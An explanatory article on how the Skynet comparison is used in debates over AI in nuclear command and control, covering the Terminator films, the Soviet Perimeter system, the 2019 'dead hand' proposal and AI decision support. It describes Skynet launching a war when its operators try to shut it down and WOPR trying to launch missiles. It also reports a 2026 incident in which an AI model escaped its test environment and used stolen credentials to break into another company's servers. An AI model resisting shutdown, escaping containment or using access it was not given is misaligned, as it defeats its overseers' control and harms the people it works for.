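# Skynet as a reference point in debates over AI in nuclear command and control

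## Skynet in the films and how nuclear command works

Skynet is the American defence computer in the *Terminator* films. The military puts it in charge of the country's nuclear weapons, it becomes self-aware, and it starts a nuclear war against humanity. James Cameron and Gale Anne Hurd created it for *The Terminator* (1984), and its name has become shorthand for almost any dangerous machine.

Since 2019, Skynet has come up repeatedly in a more specialised debate about how far to automate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 comprises the sensors, networks, procedures and people that detect an attack, inform the president and carry launch orders. The debate has covered a 2019 proposal for an American system of automated retaliation, the use of AI to advise commanders, and a 2024 statement by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.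 Judging whether any of this resembles Skynet requires knowing fairly precisely what Skynet does and how real nuclear command works.

### What Skynet does

In the first film, Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, explains Skynet in only a few lines. It was a new and powerful network of defence computers that the military trusted to run everything. Reese says it came to see all people as a threat, including its own side, and "decided our fate in a microsecond", choosing to exterminate humanity.

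*Terminator 2* (1991) tells the story more fully. Cyberdyne Systems becomes the largest supplier of military computers, and stealth bombers with its computers fly without crews and perform perfectly. Congress then passes a bill to fund Skynet, which goes online on 4 August 1997. In the dialogue that ABC News' *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026) reprints, "Human decisions are removed from strategic defense" and the system begins to learn "at a geometric rate". It becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet then launches missiles at Russia, and three billion people die.

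Filmsite's *Terminator 2* summary describes Skynet's attack on Russia as retaliation for the attempt to unplug the system, while ABC News describes it as a way to provoke a counterstrike on the United States. The two accounts are compatible, since the first gives the motive and the second the method. Skynet's plan to destroy America with Russian missiles works only because Russia's deterrent operates as designed.

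Anyone who likens a real system to Skynet may be making any of three claims:

- People hand launch authority, the power to order the use of nuclear weapons, to a machine.
- The machine forms aims of its own.
- People cannot stop it in time.

In *Terminator 2*, a machine is given launch authority, forms its own aims and can't be stopped in time, but each of these could happen without the others. Handing over launch authority is a political decision. People in the film make it deliberately, because computers have a good record flying bombers, and nothing goes wrong for twenty-five days. Whether a machine forms its own aims depends on how it works internally, whatever its legal powers. Whether people can stop it depends partly on how many minutes they have and partly on who controls the off switch. In the film, Skynet starts the war when people try to shut it down.

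People use the name Skynet for cases that share only some features of the system in the films. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and used stolen credentials to get into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to ABC News, people began calling the date "Skynet Day", although the incident did not involve nuclear weapons. The comparison was based on a machine acting in ways its makers had not anticipated.

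### The doomsday machine and WOPR

Two older films usually come up alongside the *Terminator* series. In *‘Skynet’ Revisited*, an article for the Arms Control Association, Klare (2020) groups all three as visions of machines that can start a nuclear war.

In Stanley Kubrick's satire *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a rogue American general sends bombers against the Soviet Union, and the leadership in Washington cannot call all of them back. The Soviets have a doomsday machine that will automatically destroy the world if nuclear weapons hit their territory, but they have not yet told anyone. The Soviet ambassador explains that it was to be announced at the Party Congress on Monday because the premier loves surprises. In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) quotes the writer Eric Schlosser, who says that keeping the device secret defeats its purpose of deterring an American attack.

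The doomsday machine closely resembles Skynet in that it has launch authority and people can't stop it, but unlike Skynet, it doesn't learn and has no aims. Its builders wanted a response that no one could call off, because a threat that someone might withdraw at the last minute would deter less.

*WarGames* (1983) begins with a drill in which many of the officers in American missile bunkers refuse to turn their launch keys. Engineers conclude that people are the weak point and give control of the missiles to WOPR, a supercomputer that runs simulated wars and learns from them. David Lightman, a teenage hacker, breaks into WOPR while looking for a games company and starts a round of "Global Thermonuclear War". WOPR cannot tell a simulation from a real war, so it keeps playing after he disconnects. It fills the screens at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, with imaginary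 Soviet bombers and submarines.

The officers at NORAD believe the screens. They avoid retaliating by waiting for damage reports from the bases supposedly under attack, and the bases report none. WOPR then tries to fire the missiles itself by guessing the launch codes. Nobody dares to unplug it, because a safeguard would launch everything if the computer went dead. Lightman and the machine's inventor have it play tic-tac-toe against itself until it learns that some games have no winner and stops trying to launch.

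WOPR tries to win because its programmers gave it that goal. The danger in *WarGames* comes from error. False data reaches people who must act fast, and the people who might have refused to launch are no longer there. This film is the most relevant of the three to how nuclear command can go wrong in reality.

### Detect, decide, direct

American NC3 is made up of many separate systems, not one computer. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites an estimate of more than 200 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Some are very old. A network that helps transmit launch orders, first fielded in 1963, still ran on floppy disks in 2016.

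The work falls into three steps.

To detect an attack, satellites and ground radars watch for missiles, and computers process the signals. Officers at NORAD then judge whether a warning is real. They compare readings from independent types of sensors so that one faulty instrument cannot by itself convince them that an attack is under way.

In the decision step, commanders brief the president, who alone has the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Much of the planning is done beforehand. From 1960, the United States kept a single war plan with set options for striking first and for striking back. This step also includes decision support, which is software that gathers data, assesses a threat or suggests options but leaves the decision to a person. Much of the current interest in AI is in this kind of software.

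Directing the forces means sending them the order in a form they can verify. Crews in missile bunkers, submarines and bombers then carry it out. Nobody can recall a missile after launch.

All of this has to happen within the flight time of the incoming weapons. According to Klare, an intercontinental missile launched from land during the Cold War would have taken up to 30 minutes to arrive. The usual figure for a missile from a submarine, which can fire from much nearer its target, is about 15 minutes. Detecting and checking the attack takes the first part of that time and transmitting the order takes the last, which leaves the president a few minutes to decide. The president may also choose to wait, because a country with a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, does not have to respond before the first warheads land. Both superpowers nevertheless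 kept part of their forces ready to launch on warning alone.

The warnings were sometimes wrong. Disarmament researcher John Borrie describes three false alarms in a chapter of Boulanin's edited volume *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019). In one, in November 1979, somebody at NORAD loaded a training tape by mistake, and the warning computers showed a Soviet attack until operators checked the radars. In another, on 3 June 1980, NORAD telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at 2:26 a.m. to report 220 incoming missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was preparing to tell the president when a third call cancelled the alarm. A failed computer chip that cost less than a dollar had caused it.

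In the third case, in September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, did not believe the report because he thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five. The satellites had picked up reflections off clouds.

In all three, the machines failed at detection and people caught the failure before it became a decision. Borrie compares the whole system to a dumb-bell. One weight is detection and warning, the other is the response after an order, and both are already heavily automated. The bar between them is assessment and decision, which humans still carry out, as far as outsiders know. The worry is that automation will shorten the bar until the weights touch. In this model, where automation is used matters more than how much of it there is, so a country could automate much of either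 end without coming close to Skynet.

### Perimeter

The real system closest to the one in the films is the Soviet Perimeter, better known as the Dead Hand. It entered service in 1985 to ensure that Soviet missiles would launch even if an American strike had killed the leadership. Borrie links it to Moscow's fear in the early 1980s that a first strike could destroy its command system and that Ronald Reagan's planned missile defences would then stop any surviving missiles. The fear must have predated Reagan's presidency, though, because work on the system's special rockets had begun in 1974.

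Most of what outsiders know about how it works comes from former insiders, especially Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Soviet rocket forces who spoke at length with the journalist Nicholas Thompson. According to that account, the sequence is as follows.

1. In a crisis, a high official switches the system on. Until then it lies mostly dormant.
2. A network of sensors looks for the shaking of the ground, the radiation and the jump in air pressure that nuclear explosions on Soviet soil would cause.
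3. If the sensors register an explosion, the system checks its communication links to the General Staff. If the links are alive and some time passes, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, with no further sign of attack, it shuts down, on the assumption that someone is still there to give orders.
4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes at once to the officers on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal layers of command.
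5. The officers launch command rockets. These carry radio transmitters instead of warheads, and as they cross the country they broadcast the order to fire to silos, bombers and submarines.

Borrie compares the machinery to an automated telephone exchange, which follows if–then rules and has no intelligence. He uses "Perimeter" for the rockets and "Dead Hand" for the larger system that could use them. The United States had similar radio rockets but never connected them to sensors in this way because it feared an accident.

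Perimeter was meant to reduce the pressure on Soviet leaders to launch quickly, as well as to threaten retaliation. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would still follow if the warning proved true. Without it, the leader might have felt bound to launch within minutes. Yet the Soviets kept the system secret from the Americans, as in *Dr. Strangelove*, and so gave up whatever deterrent effect it might have had.

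Soviet witnesses contradict one another on how automatic the Dead Hand system was. Colonel General Varfolomey Korobushin, formerly of the rocket forces' staff, said in 1992 that it would fire all missiles automatically, even if every command centre had been destroyed. Colonel General Andrian Danilevich of the General Staff said that year that the military had considered automatic triggers but rejected them as too dangerous. Vitaly Katayev, a senior Communist Party adviser on arms, said in 1993 that the system was working by the early 1980s but was not completely automatic. Viktor Surikov, from a missile research institute, gave an account that conflicts with Korobushin's. He said that designers had drawn up an automatic version, but that Marshal Sergey Akhromeyev had turned it down on Korobushin's advice.

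Most likely there were two designs, a fully automatic one that the leadership rejected and a semi-automatic one that it built. Later research tends to support this. Bruce Blair, a former US Air Force officer who did much to make the system known in the West, described automatic firing in 1993 but was calling the retaliation semi-automatic by 2007. Most accounts now keep people in the chain, though they disagree about how many. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Thompson's article, describes one man in the bunker, while Field describes three officers.

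Perimeter's current status is less certain. In 2009 ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action* included an assessment that the system was in place but on lower alert, and in 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that it was operational. Klare cites Russian media reports that it now uses some form of AI. None of this is independent confirmation, and Russian officials have an interest in others believing that the system works. Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, publicly alluded to the Dead Hand in 2025 during a quarrel with Donald Trump, who replied by announcing that he had moved two nuclear submarines.

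Perimeter differs from Skynet in that it passes launch authority to people, though it is unclear how much those people would decide. The historian David Hoffman, whom Borrie quotes, suggests that a Perimeter duty officer may be "just another cog in an automatic, regimented system", drilled to follow a checklist that superiors have already approved. Blair said much the same of American missile crews. In the opening drill of *WarGames*, by contrast, many crew members do not turn the key despite their orders.

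## The 2019 proposal for an American "dead hand" and the replies to it

The United States never built a counterpart to Perimeter. In August 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, that the country might now need one. Both had designed courses on nuclear command for the US Air Force. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons leave American leaders too little time to detect an attack, decide on a response and give the order, a problem they call attack-time compression. One remedy they consider is an AI system that would take over all three steps.

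"America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" itself brought Skynet into the argument. It predicted that its suggestion would "generate comparisons" to the doomsday machine, WOPR and Skynet. It did not then explain why the comparisons fail, but said that the films' "prophetic imagery" was "quickly becoming reality". Near the end, it warned against dismissing the experts who fear that designers cannot control what they build.

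### How much time is left

Lowther and McGiffin list newer weapons that they think make the Cold War flight times obsolete. Hypersonic glide vehicles, such as Russia's Avangard, launch on an intercontinental missile and then glide at close to Mach 20, manoeuvring so that their target stays unclear until the last seconds. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and take indirect routes to avoid radar. One Russian firm sells a launcher that looks like a shipping container. Hypersonic cruise missiles, still in development in 2019, fly under power at Mach 5 all the way to the target. Lowther and McGiffin worry that an enemy would use some of these weapons in an opening attack on NC3 itself, after which no order could get out.

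The article uses the figure of six minutes in two ways. It first quotes Rich Moore, a RAND engineer, who says a hypersonic cruise missile might take six minutes from launch to impact. It later says a president may have "at most, six minutes to make a decision". The decision time should be shorter than the flight time, because detection and transmission use up part of the flight. Six minutes also implies a launch from nearby, since a missile at Mach 5 covers only about 550 kilometres in that time. A missile from a submarine off the coast could reach Washington but not the silos of the Great Plains, so the figure describes a threat to the president's life more than to the arsenal.

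In *Whither Skynet?*, a reply published on the same website on 11 September, Luke O'Brien (2019) denies that the strategic picture has changed much. He argues that a glide vehicle is slower over a long distance than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so leaders get more warning. They might not know where the warheads will land, but they would probably know how many are coming. Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo that Lowther and McGiffin also list, could hit a port but could not reach Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, the headquarters of US Strategic Command. O'Brien concedes that cruise missiles fired from off the coast are a real problem, but the United States has faced it for decades. He doubts that it is worse now than when dozens of nuclear-powered attack submarines could have carried such missiles. He adds that Vladimir Putin has said openly that the new weapons are meant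 to get through American missile defences.

O'Brien seems right about speed, but warning time also depends on when sensors detect a weapon. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, agrees that glide weapons are not much faster than intercontinental missiles, but estimates that they cut decision time to single-digit minutes because they steer around sensors and come into view late. The two positions can be reconciled. Satellites should detect a glide vehicle's booster at launch, as they would any other large missile, but ground radars, which supply the second, independent reading, would pick up a low-flying glider much later. Leaders would then mostly lose time to confirm a warning, which is a serious loss given how often first warnings have been wrong.

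### Four options

Before they get to AI, Lowther and McGiffin set out three other ways to escape the problem:

- Build a stronger second strike, for example by replacing missiles in silos with missiles that move by road and rail. The country would have to accept that it would absorb the first blow, with many dead and perhaps its leaders among them.
- Strike first, on intelligence that an adversary is preparing to attack. They call this "antithetical to American values", but possibly more acceptable than the destruction of American society.
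- Put the adversary in equal danger by placing nuclear missiles close to its borders or coasts, in the hope that fear brings it to the negotiating table. They credit this approach with producing the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and admit that it fails if a single power such as China refuses to take part.

Peter Singer, who wrote the 2026 article, told Motherboard in 2019 that some of the proposal's ideas crossed into "bad science fictionland". But the one that stood out to him was striking first, because it would lower the threshold for using nuclear weapons.

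The fourth option is the AI system. The president would decide in advance which response should follow each kind of attack. If an attack came, the AI would detect it, pick the matching response from the approved list and direct the forces to carry it out. In his reply to critics that October, *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) described this as a shift from detect-decide-direct to "decide-detect-direct". American war planning already relied on set options, but having an AI choose among them during an attack would be new.

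This is also why Lowther and McGiffin say their system goes well beyond Perimeter, which they regard as an automated dead man's switch. In their proposal, "the system itself would determine the response" from its own assessment of the incoming threat. Perimeter gives launch authority to officers in a bunker, but Lowther and McGiffin mention nobody in that position. Perimeter also waits for nuclear explosions on home soil, whereas the American system, as Field notes, would not necessarily wait for a detonation. "Dead hand" is therefore a rather mild name for the American system, which could act while the president was alive and before any warhead had landed.

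Elsewhere the article describes a more limited role for AI. The authors think a "general" AI that learns would be very hard to design for this job, since it could not practise nuclear war repeatedly as the program AlphaGo Zero practised Go, and that a "narrow" system with limited powers of analysis would be easier. They write that AI is "perhaps best poised to assist humans" in detecting an attack and matching it to a planned option, but that this would ease the time pressure only "to a small degree". The article thus describes an advisory system as well as one that could launch weapons, but by its own account the advisory system would not solve the problem it set out to address.

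Field wrote that Lowther and McGiffin "clearly appear to favor" the AI-based solution, a machine that would launch nuclear weapons, but their text gives them some grounds to object. They concede that AI's failures are "numerous". They also say that whether America builds such a system or takes another path is "not our primary concern", and that they mainly want people to face the shrinking time for decisions. Lowther complained in October that critics had made a straw man of the article, in which AI was one of four possibilities, and that the title was there to attract readers. The passage that Field quotes doesn't support his claim either, since it calls for an assured ability to strike back and never mentions AI.

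The arrangement of the article does support him. The AI system appears in the third paragraph, before the alternatives, and gives the article its title. It returns at the end as the approach that "could overcome" the problem, just after the authors say that each of the other three has drawbacks. On balance, "favor" is a fair reading. Field's headline, in which the experts "propose having AI control nuclear weapons", is too strong for an article qualified by "may" and "might" at nearly every important point.

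### Whether a second strike is enough

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania whom Field interviewed, thought that the United States would not build such a system because it trusts its second-strike capability. A country that can always retaliate can tolerate some loss of warning time. O'Brien similarly notes that some American ballistic missile submarines are always at sea, where an attack on their bases cannot reach them. In Field's summary, the proposers reply that a second strike comes only after a first strike has already happened.

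An AI system that fired back within six minutes would not stop the incoming missiles or save the people they were aimed at. It could save American missiles still in their silos by launching them before they are hit. It might also deter an enemy who hopes to get away with a surprise attack, but American submarines already provide much of that deterrence.

Lowther and McGiffin have a better case on command, because submarines still need an order to launch. Surviving weapons are of little use if the president is dead and the communication links are down. Lowther's October article relies on this point. He fears that the peacetime command network and its survivable wartime backup could both fail before leaders have worked through their options.

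O'Brien answers with cheaper remedies, including mobile command posts, redundant infrastructure and an Air Force One that can refuel in mid-air to keep the president aloft longer. He also suggests sending submarines out with a letter of last resort, as Britain does. Each new British prime minister writes to the submarine captains with instructions in case an attack destroys the country. The letter is a dead hand of a sort, and as in the AI proposal, a leader decides before the attack. But people carry out the instructions, after the attack and with no six-minute deadline. A day before O'Brien's reply appeared, James Winnefeld (2019), a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, similarly argued that an option to delay the response would make everyone safer.

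Lowther and McGiffin's deeper claim is about perception, since deterrence works only if adversaries believe that retaliation will come. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) provides some evidence on whether automation makes a nuclear threat more convincing. It reports surveys of more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. In some versions, a system would launch automatically if it detected an intervention, while in others humans kept control. Automation made the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would launch. It made the parliamentarians nine points more likely to support backing down, even though they did not on average find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz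 suggest that the parliamentarians may have been less sure of the odds.

This gives Lowther and McGiffin some support, though the scenario is very different from theirs. A human leader's threat to start a nuclear war over Estonia is hard to believe, so automation could make it much more credible. It could add less to a threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on American cities, which is already easy to believe. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that NATO countries should not automate launch, and that the surest protection against automated threats is a stronger second strike, which was the first option on the 2019 list.

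### False and missing data

Horowitz's other objection was that an early-warning algorithm would have to learn entirely from simulated data, because no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles. Lowther and McGiffin partly concede this when they say that nuclear conflict allows no iterative learning. The narrow system they prefer would reduce this problem but not remove it, because programmers who write rules by hand must also guess what a real attack would look like.

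O'Brien thinks the system would receive bad inputs even if it were trained well. Before a crisis, an adversary has every reason to flood American sensors with misleading data, and once fighting starts, it will attack the satellites and communication networks that carry the data. The proposers use Go as an example, but O'Brien notes that Go players can see where every stone is, even if they don't know each other's intentions. In a war, the system would lack such reliable information. O'Brien allows that people would struggle too, but he sees no sign that a computer would do better and suspects that it would do worse.

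O'Brien does not oppose AI in general. In 1962 American intelligence photographed a Soviet freighter, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base known for storing warheads, and photographed it again unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the missile crisis ended. He would welcome using software to make such connections, as long as it remains an aid to the people who decide.

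Lowther replied that critics hold machines to a standard of perfection that they never apply to people, who make mistakes from stress, bias and groupthink. He wrote that the country has avoided nuclear accidents through layers of safeguards, and that AI would need the same. He also expected AI to overcome its 2019 limits, and its progress since then has proved him largely right. But in 2026 Singer still listed the lack of training data as a barrier, along with the difficulty of building systems that an opponent cannot mislead. Better models don't solve the data problem, because there is still no record of past nuclear wars to train them on. Layers of safeguards would also work against the system's purpose of saving time, since checking a warning against more sensors and more people takes time.

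### Petrov's five missiles

Many of the critics cite Stanislav Petrov, and the false alarm of 26 September 1983 makes a good test case. Kallenborn (2022) writes in a later article for the Bulletin, *Giving an AI control of nuclear weapons*, that the Soviet computer reported an attack with the highest confidence. Petrov doubted the report because it showed only a small number of missiles, the detection system was new, and radar showed nothing to confirm an attack.

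Accounts of what he did next differ. Kallenborn writes that he did nothing. Klare writes that he waited and then told his superiors he believed it was a computer error. Lauren Kahn, in a 2022 article for War on the Rocks, also writes that he reported an error to his superiors. Most likely he reported a malfunction rather than an attack. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) adds that he received an official reprimand for not following protocol.

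In 1983, one officer in a human-run system, Petrov, caught the error at the detection stage. He could not order a launch himself. If he had reported the warning as genuine, Soviet leaders would have had minutes to decide, and nobody knows what they would have done.

If Perimeter had been ready and switched on during the 1983 false alarm, it would almost certainly have done nothing. Sunlight on clouds produces no shock wave or radiation for its sensors to detect, and the links to the General Staff were working. It is less certain what the leaders would have done. They might have believed the alarm and been content to wait, as the designers hoped, or they might have launched anyway.

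The 2019 proposal is harder to judge, because that system would act on warning of an attack. Kallenborn argues that if Petrov had been a machine, instructed to respond automatically whenever confidence was high enough, the error would have started a nuclear war. He is right about a machine with that rule and the power to launch. But Lowther and McGiffin do not specify how confident the system must be, how many types of sensor must agree, how large an attack must be to trigger a response, or whether anyone could call the response off. A cautious president could approve a list under which the system would respond only after radar confirmation and only to attacks of more than five missiles, in which case it would not have launched in 1983.

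Such a list would defeat much of the system's purpose. The attack that Lowther and McGiffin fear could consist of only a few missiles, aimed at command posts and hard for radar to detect. Under a rule that treats a small number of missiles and an empty radar screen as signs of a false alarm, the system would dismiss that attack too. If the president loosened the rule enough to catch it, the system might well launch in response to reflections like those that caused the 1983 false alarm. A human officer would face the same dilemma, but an officer who made a mistake would only be warning the president, whereas the system would be ordering missile crews to launch.

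False data plays no part in the war Skynet starts, and the films never show it misreading a sensor. It might have recognised the reflections and ignored them, or used the alarm as a pretext, and the story does not settle which. The comparison fits the 2019 proposal in that a machine would in practice hold launch authority, though only over responses the president had approved. It fits badly on motive, because the proposal leans towards a narrow system with no aims of its own. Whether people could stop the system in time depends on an override, which the proposal does not discuss, and six minutes would leave little chance to use one.

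### The public reaction

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the idea within weeks. At a conference at Georgetown University that September, he said he had read the article and his immediate answer was "No. We do not." He called nuclear command and control "the ultimate human decision". His rejection carried weight because he described himself as the strongest proponent of military AI his audience would find. However, his centre had no part in modernising NC3, and the decision was not his to make. Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019), which reported the speech, opened with references to *WarGames* and *Terminator*. Although he opposed the proposal, Shanahan dismissed talk of a "Terminator/SkyNet worst case scenario" as mostly uninformed hype.

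The other critics also made little use of Skynet. O'Brien uses the name only in his title, and his jokes in the text are about Alexa and Bing. Field refers to *Dr. Strangelove* and to HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Skynet appears only below his article, where one reader asked whether the authors would give their AI that name. The Jerusalem Post, reporting on a different Bulletin article, warned of a "Terminator-style" nuclear war and then explained that the experts feared hacking, technical errors and misjudgement, not a hostile takeover by AI. Nearly all of these writers use the film to get the reader's attention, then discuss a machine that makes factual errors.

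The title of Lowther and McGiffin's follow-up in War on the Rocks on 28 March 2024, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, suggests that they have not changed their minds. Governments do not appear to have taken their advice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. He ranked automated launch among the gravest risks but thought it relatively easy to prohibit. By then he was more concerned about AI in the intelligence and advice that reach a president, where its influence is harder to see.

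## The Skynet comparison when AI advises and humans decide

American officials openly want the kind of AI that worries Shanahan. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, said in a speech that the command was developing "AI-enabled, human led, decision support tools". The tools would help leaders respond when time was short, but Cotton said that AI must never make the decisions. 404 Media's *Why the US General In Charge of Nuclear Weapons Said He Needs AI* reported the speech.

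The next month, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Cotton brought up *WarGames* himself. He called WOPR the AI machine "that everyone is scared about" and said that his headquarters did not have one and never would. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy at the Stevens Institute of Technology, told 404 Media, in remarks that Futurism (2024) repeated, that he thought it "safe to say that they aren't talking about Skynet". He qualified this with "if we take him at his word" and based it on Cotton's description of systems that analyse and inform rather than launch missiles.

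Both men use the films to reassure people about launch authority, and as far as outsiders can tell, that reassurance is sound. But in *WarGames*, WOPR first causes trouble by showing officers at NORAD a false attack while the decision is still theirs. Strategic Command could also be shown a false attack, even without a WOPR.

### What the officials want

TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) gives the fullest public account of the plans, drawn mostly from a panel of Air Force and Space Force officers. They and Cotton described several uses:

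- **Sifting data.** Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, said that speed was probably the most critical thing, because there will be so much data to process.
- **Routing orders.** Neuman also wants AI to find the fastest and most secure path for a message from the president to the crews. An enemy may have compromised some of the channels, and he does not think a human operator could tell which.
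- **Protecting and maintaining the network.** Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force would use AI to predict faults, plan upgrades and pick out trends in cybersecurity.
- **Preparing options.** Cotton wants to know the state of his forces sooner and to bring the president choices in minutes.

How much of this is already running is less clear. According to TWZ, AI tools already help the military monitor American airspace, process intelligence and manage maintenance, all outside NC3 proper. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* found job advertisements from General Dynamics and Lockheed Martin for AI engineers to work at Strategic Command. These show that the contractors are hiring, but not what they have installed. Still, Neuman told the panel that AI "has to be part of" the next generation of NC3. That is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's statement, about six months later,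 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into such systems.

Admiral Richard Correll has led Strategic Command since December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and still held the post in August 2026, when Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026) reported on one of his speeches. He has taken the same position as Cotton. When he took over, he spoke of turning "data advantage" into "decision advantage", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025). In his most recent statement of it, reported in GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*, he said AI will improve key decisions without replacing the humans who make them, and can flag signs of change long before an analyst would spot them. He also said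 the United States was not yet where it needed to be in fielding such technology.

### The case for an AI adviser

Most writing on the subject outside the military is hostile. Lin (2025), in the Texas National Security Review, searched for articles on AI and nuclear weapons and found several hundred, mostly negative. He thinks the fears have some basis but cover only a small part of what analysts should be discussing. The case in favour is fairly strong.

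The case for using AI only to advise begins with how little time a president would have to decide. If a submarine's missile will land in 15 minutes, checking the warning takes five and sending the order takes four, the president has six minutes left. Software that halved the time for those two steps would leave the president more than ten. Unlike the "dead hand" proposed in 2019, which would save time by taking the decision away from people at the moment of attack, this approach would give the president more time to decide.

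More time would help little if the information were confusing. Klare, though a critic, gives a fair account of how AI could help with this. Satellites, radars and aircraft send commanders more data than they can absorb, and AI could pick out what matters and help distinguish false warnings from real ones. Software that compared independent sensors within seconds might have identified the alarms of 1979 and 1980 as false before anyone telephoned the White House. The New Republic reports one modern example, though the claim comes from the company that sells the software. Officials of Rhombus Power, an AI firm with a $200 million Air Force contract, say its software helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear preparations.

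The human decision-maker also can't be assumed to be calm and well informed. On the Lawfare podcast, Joshua Keating of Vox asked whether anyone should be comforted that a human has a finger on the button. He worries more about the nuclear weapons than about the AI.

The value of faster staff work depends on whether the president can use the time that software saves. Cotton's example was a president who asks for something and gets options in "a couple of minutes" instead of a couple of hours. That would be useful in a slow crisis where the president wants a plan that nobody has prepared. It would matter less with missiles in the air, since planners have already drawn up the main responses. Faster staff work could also lead everyone to expect a faster answer, in which case the president would gain nothing.

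The way officials describe the safeguard also poses a difficulty. Neuman wants a human in the loop, a person who must take or approve a given step before the system proceeds, because AI is only as good as its data and "we have no way of actually determining" whether corrupted data has spoiled the output. A person can help with that only if they have another way to check, such as sensors of a different type. Someone who sees only the AI's summary would be no better able to detect the corruption than the AI.

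### Whether Skynet points at the wrong danger

Andrew Lohn and Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation made an early argument against the film comparison in *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They called AI and nuclear war "fiction clichés" and said that the AI of the time was a long way from computers that turn on their creators. They complained that popular culture leaves out the real threat, which in their view is that AI could raise the risk of nuclear war without ever controlling a weapon.

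AI that only advises could still lead to nuclear war by frightening the other side. Shanahan describes AI that reliably finds mobile launchers and submerged submarines, the weapons that a second-strike capability mainly depends on. A country that thought it was about to lose them might fire first. The New Republic makes a related argument about "left of launch" operations, which use cyberattacks, sabotage or bombing to disable an enemy's missiles before they take off. AI would predict the launch, and a human would approve the attack. The magazine reports that a Rhombus product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. It doubts that 78% accuracy is good enough for starting a nuclear conflict.

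Even a tool with a much better score might raise far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a tool examines 10,000 movements at missile bases, only one of which is real preparation for an attack, and wrongly flags just 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 100 false alarms for the one true alarm. An overall accuracy rate is therefore a poor measure of how well a tool detects rare events, and the Rhombus figure doesn't separate missed events from false alarms.

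Klare grants that no Pentagon plan resembles WOPR or Skynet, but he thinks the plans supply "essential building blocks" for a system in which people do less and less. Software would assess the enemy's actions and intentions, then narrow the possible responses to a short list. The president would keep the final authority and choose from that list. Klare also expects NC3 to absorb habits and data from conventional warfare. He quotes General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that NC3 was "intertwined" with JADC2, a project to connect all the services' sensors and units.

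Part of this predates AI. American presidents have chosen from prepared lists of options since 1960, and human staffs also leave options out. But a president can ask a general why an option is missing and hear the reasoning, or ask a second general. With a learned model, the reasoning may be unavailable, and if every agency uses similar models, a second opinion may repeat the first one's mistake. Klare's argument is strongest where the same software produces both the assessment and the list of options, because an error in the assessment will then make the wrong option look sensible.

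Shanahan goes further than Klare by looking outside the nuclear system. A government can announce that no machine will have launch authority, but AI can influence a decision from many places. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and a far larger number of ordinary sensors, networks and intelligence tools feed into them. A language model's summary of a conventional problem might shape one assessment, which then shapes another that reaches the president with no mention of AI. Small errors could grow along the way. Shanahan proposes that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and that the military map these indirect routes now, because in a crisis "there may be no time" to ask. He does not want to stop adoption and sees little risk in some uses, such as warhead safety.

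### How people treat a machine's advice

These arguments rely on automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output over other evidence or their own judgment. Klare quotes a 2018 RAND study's forecast that commanders would treat an AI's suggestions "as on a par with or better than those of human advisers". There are also experiments on the question.

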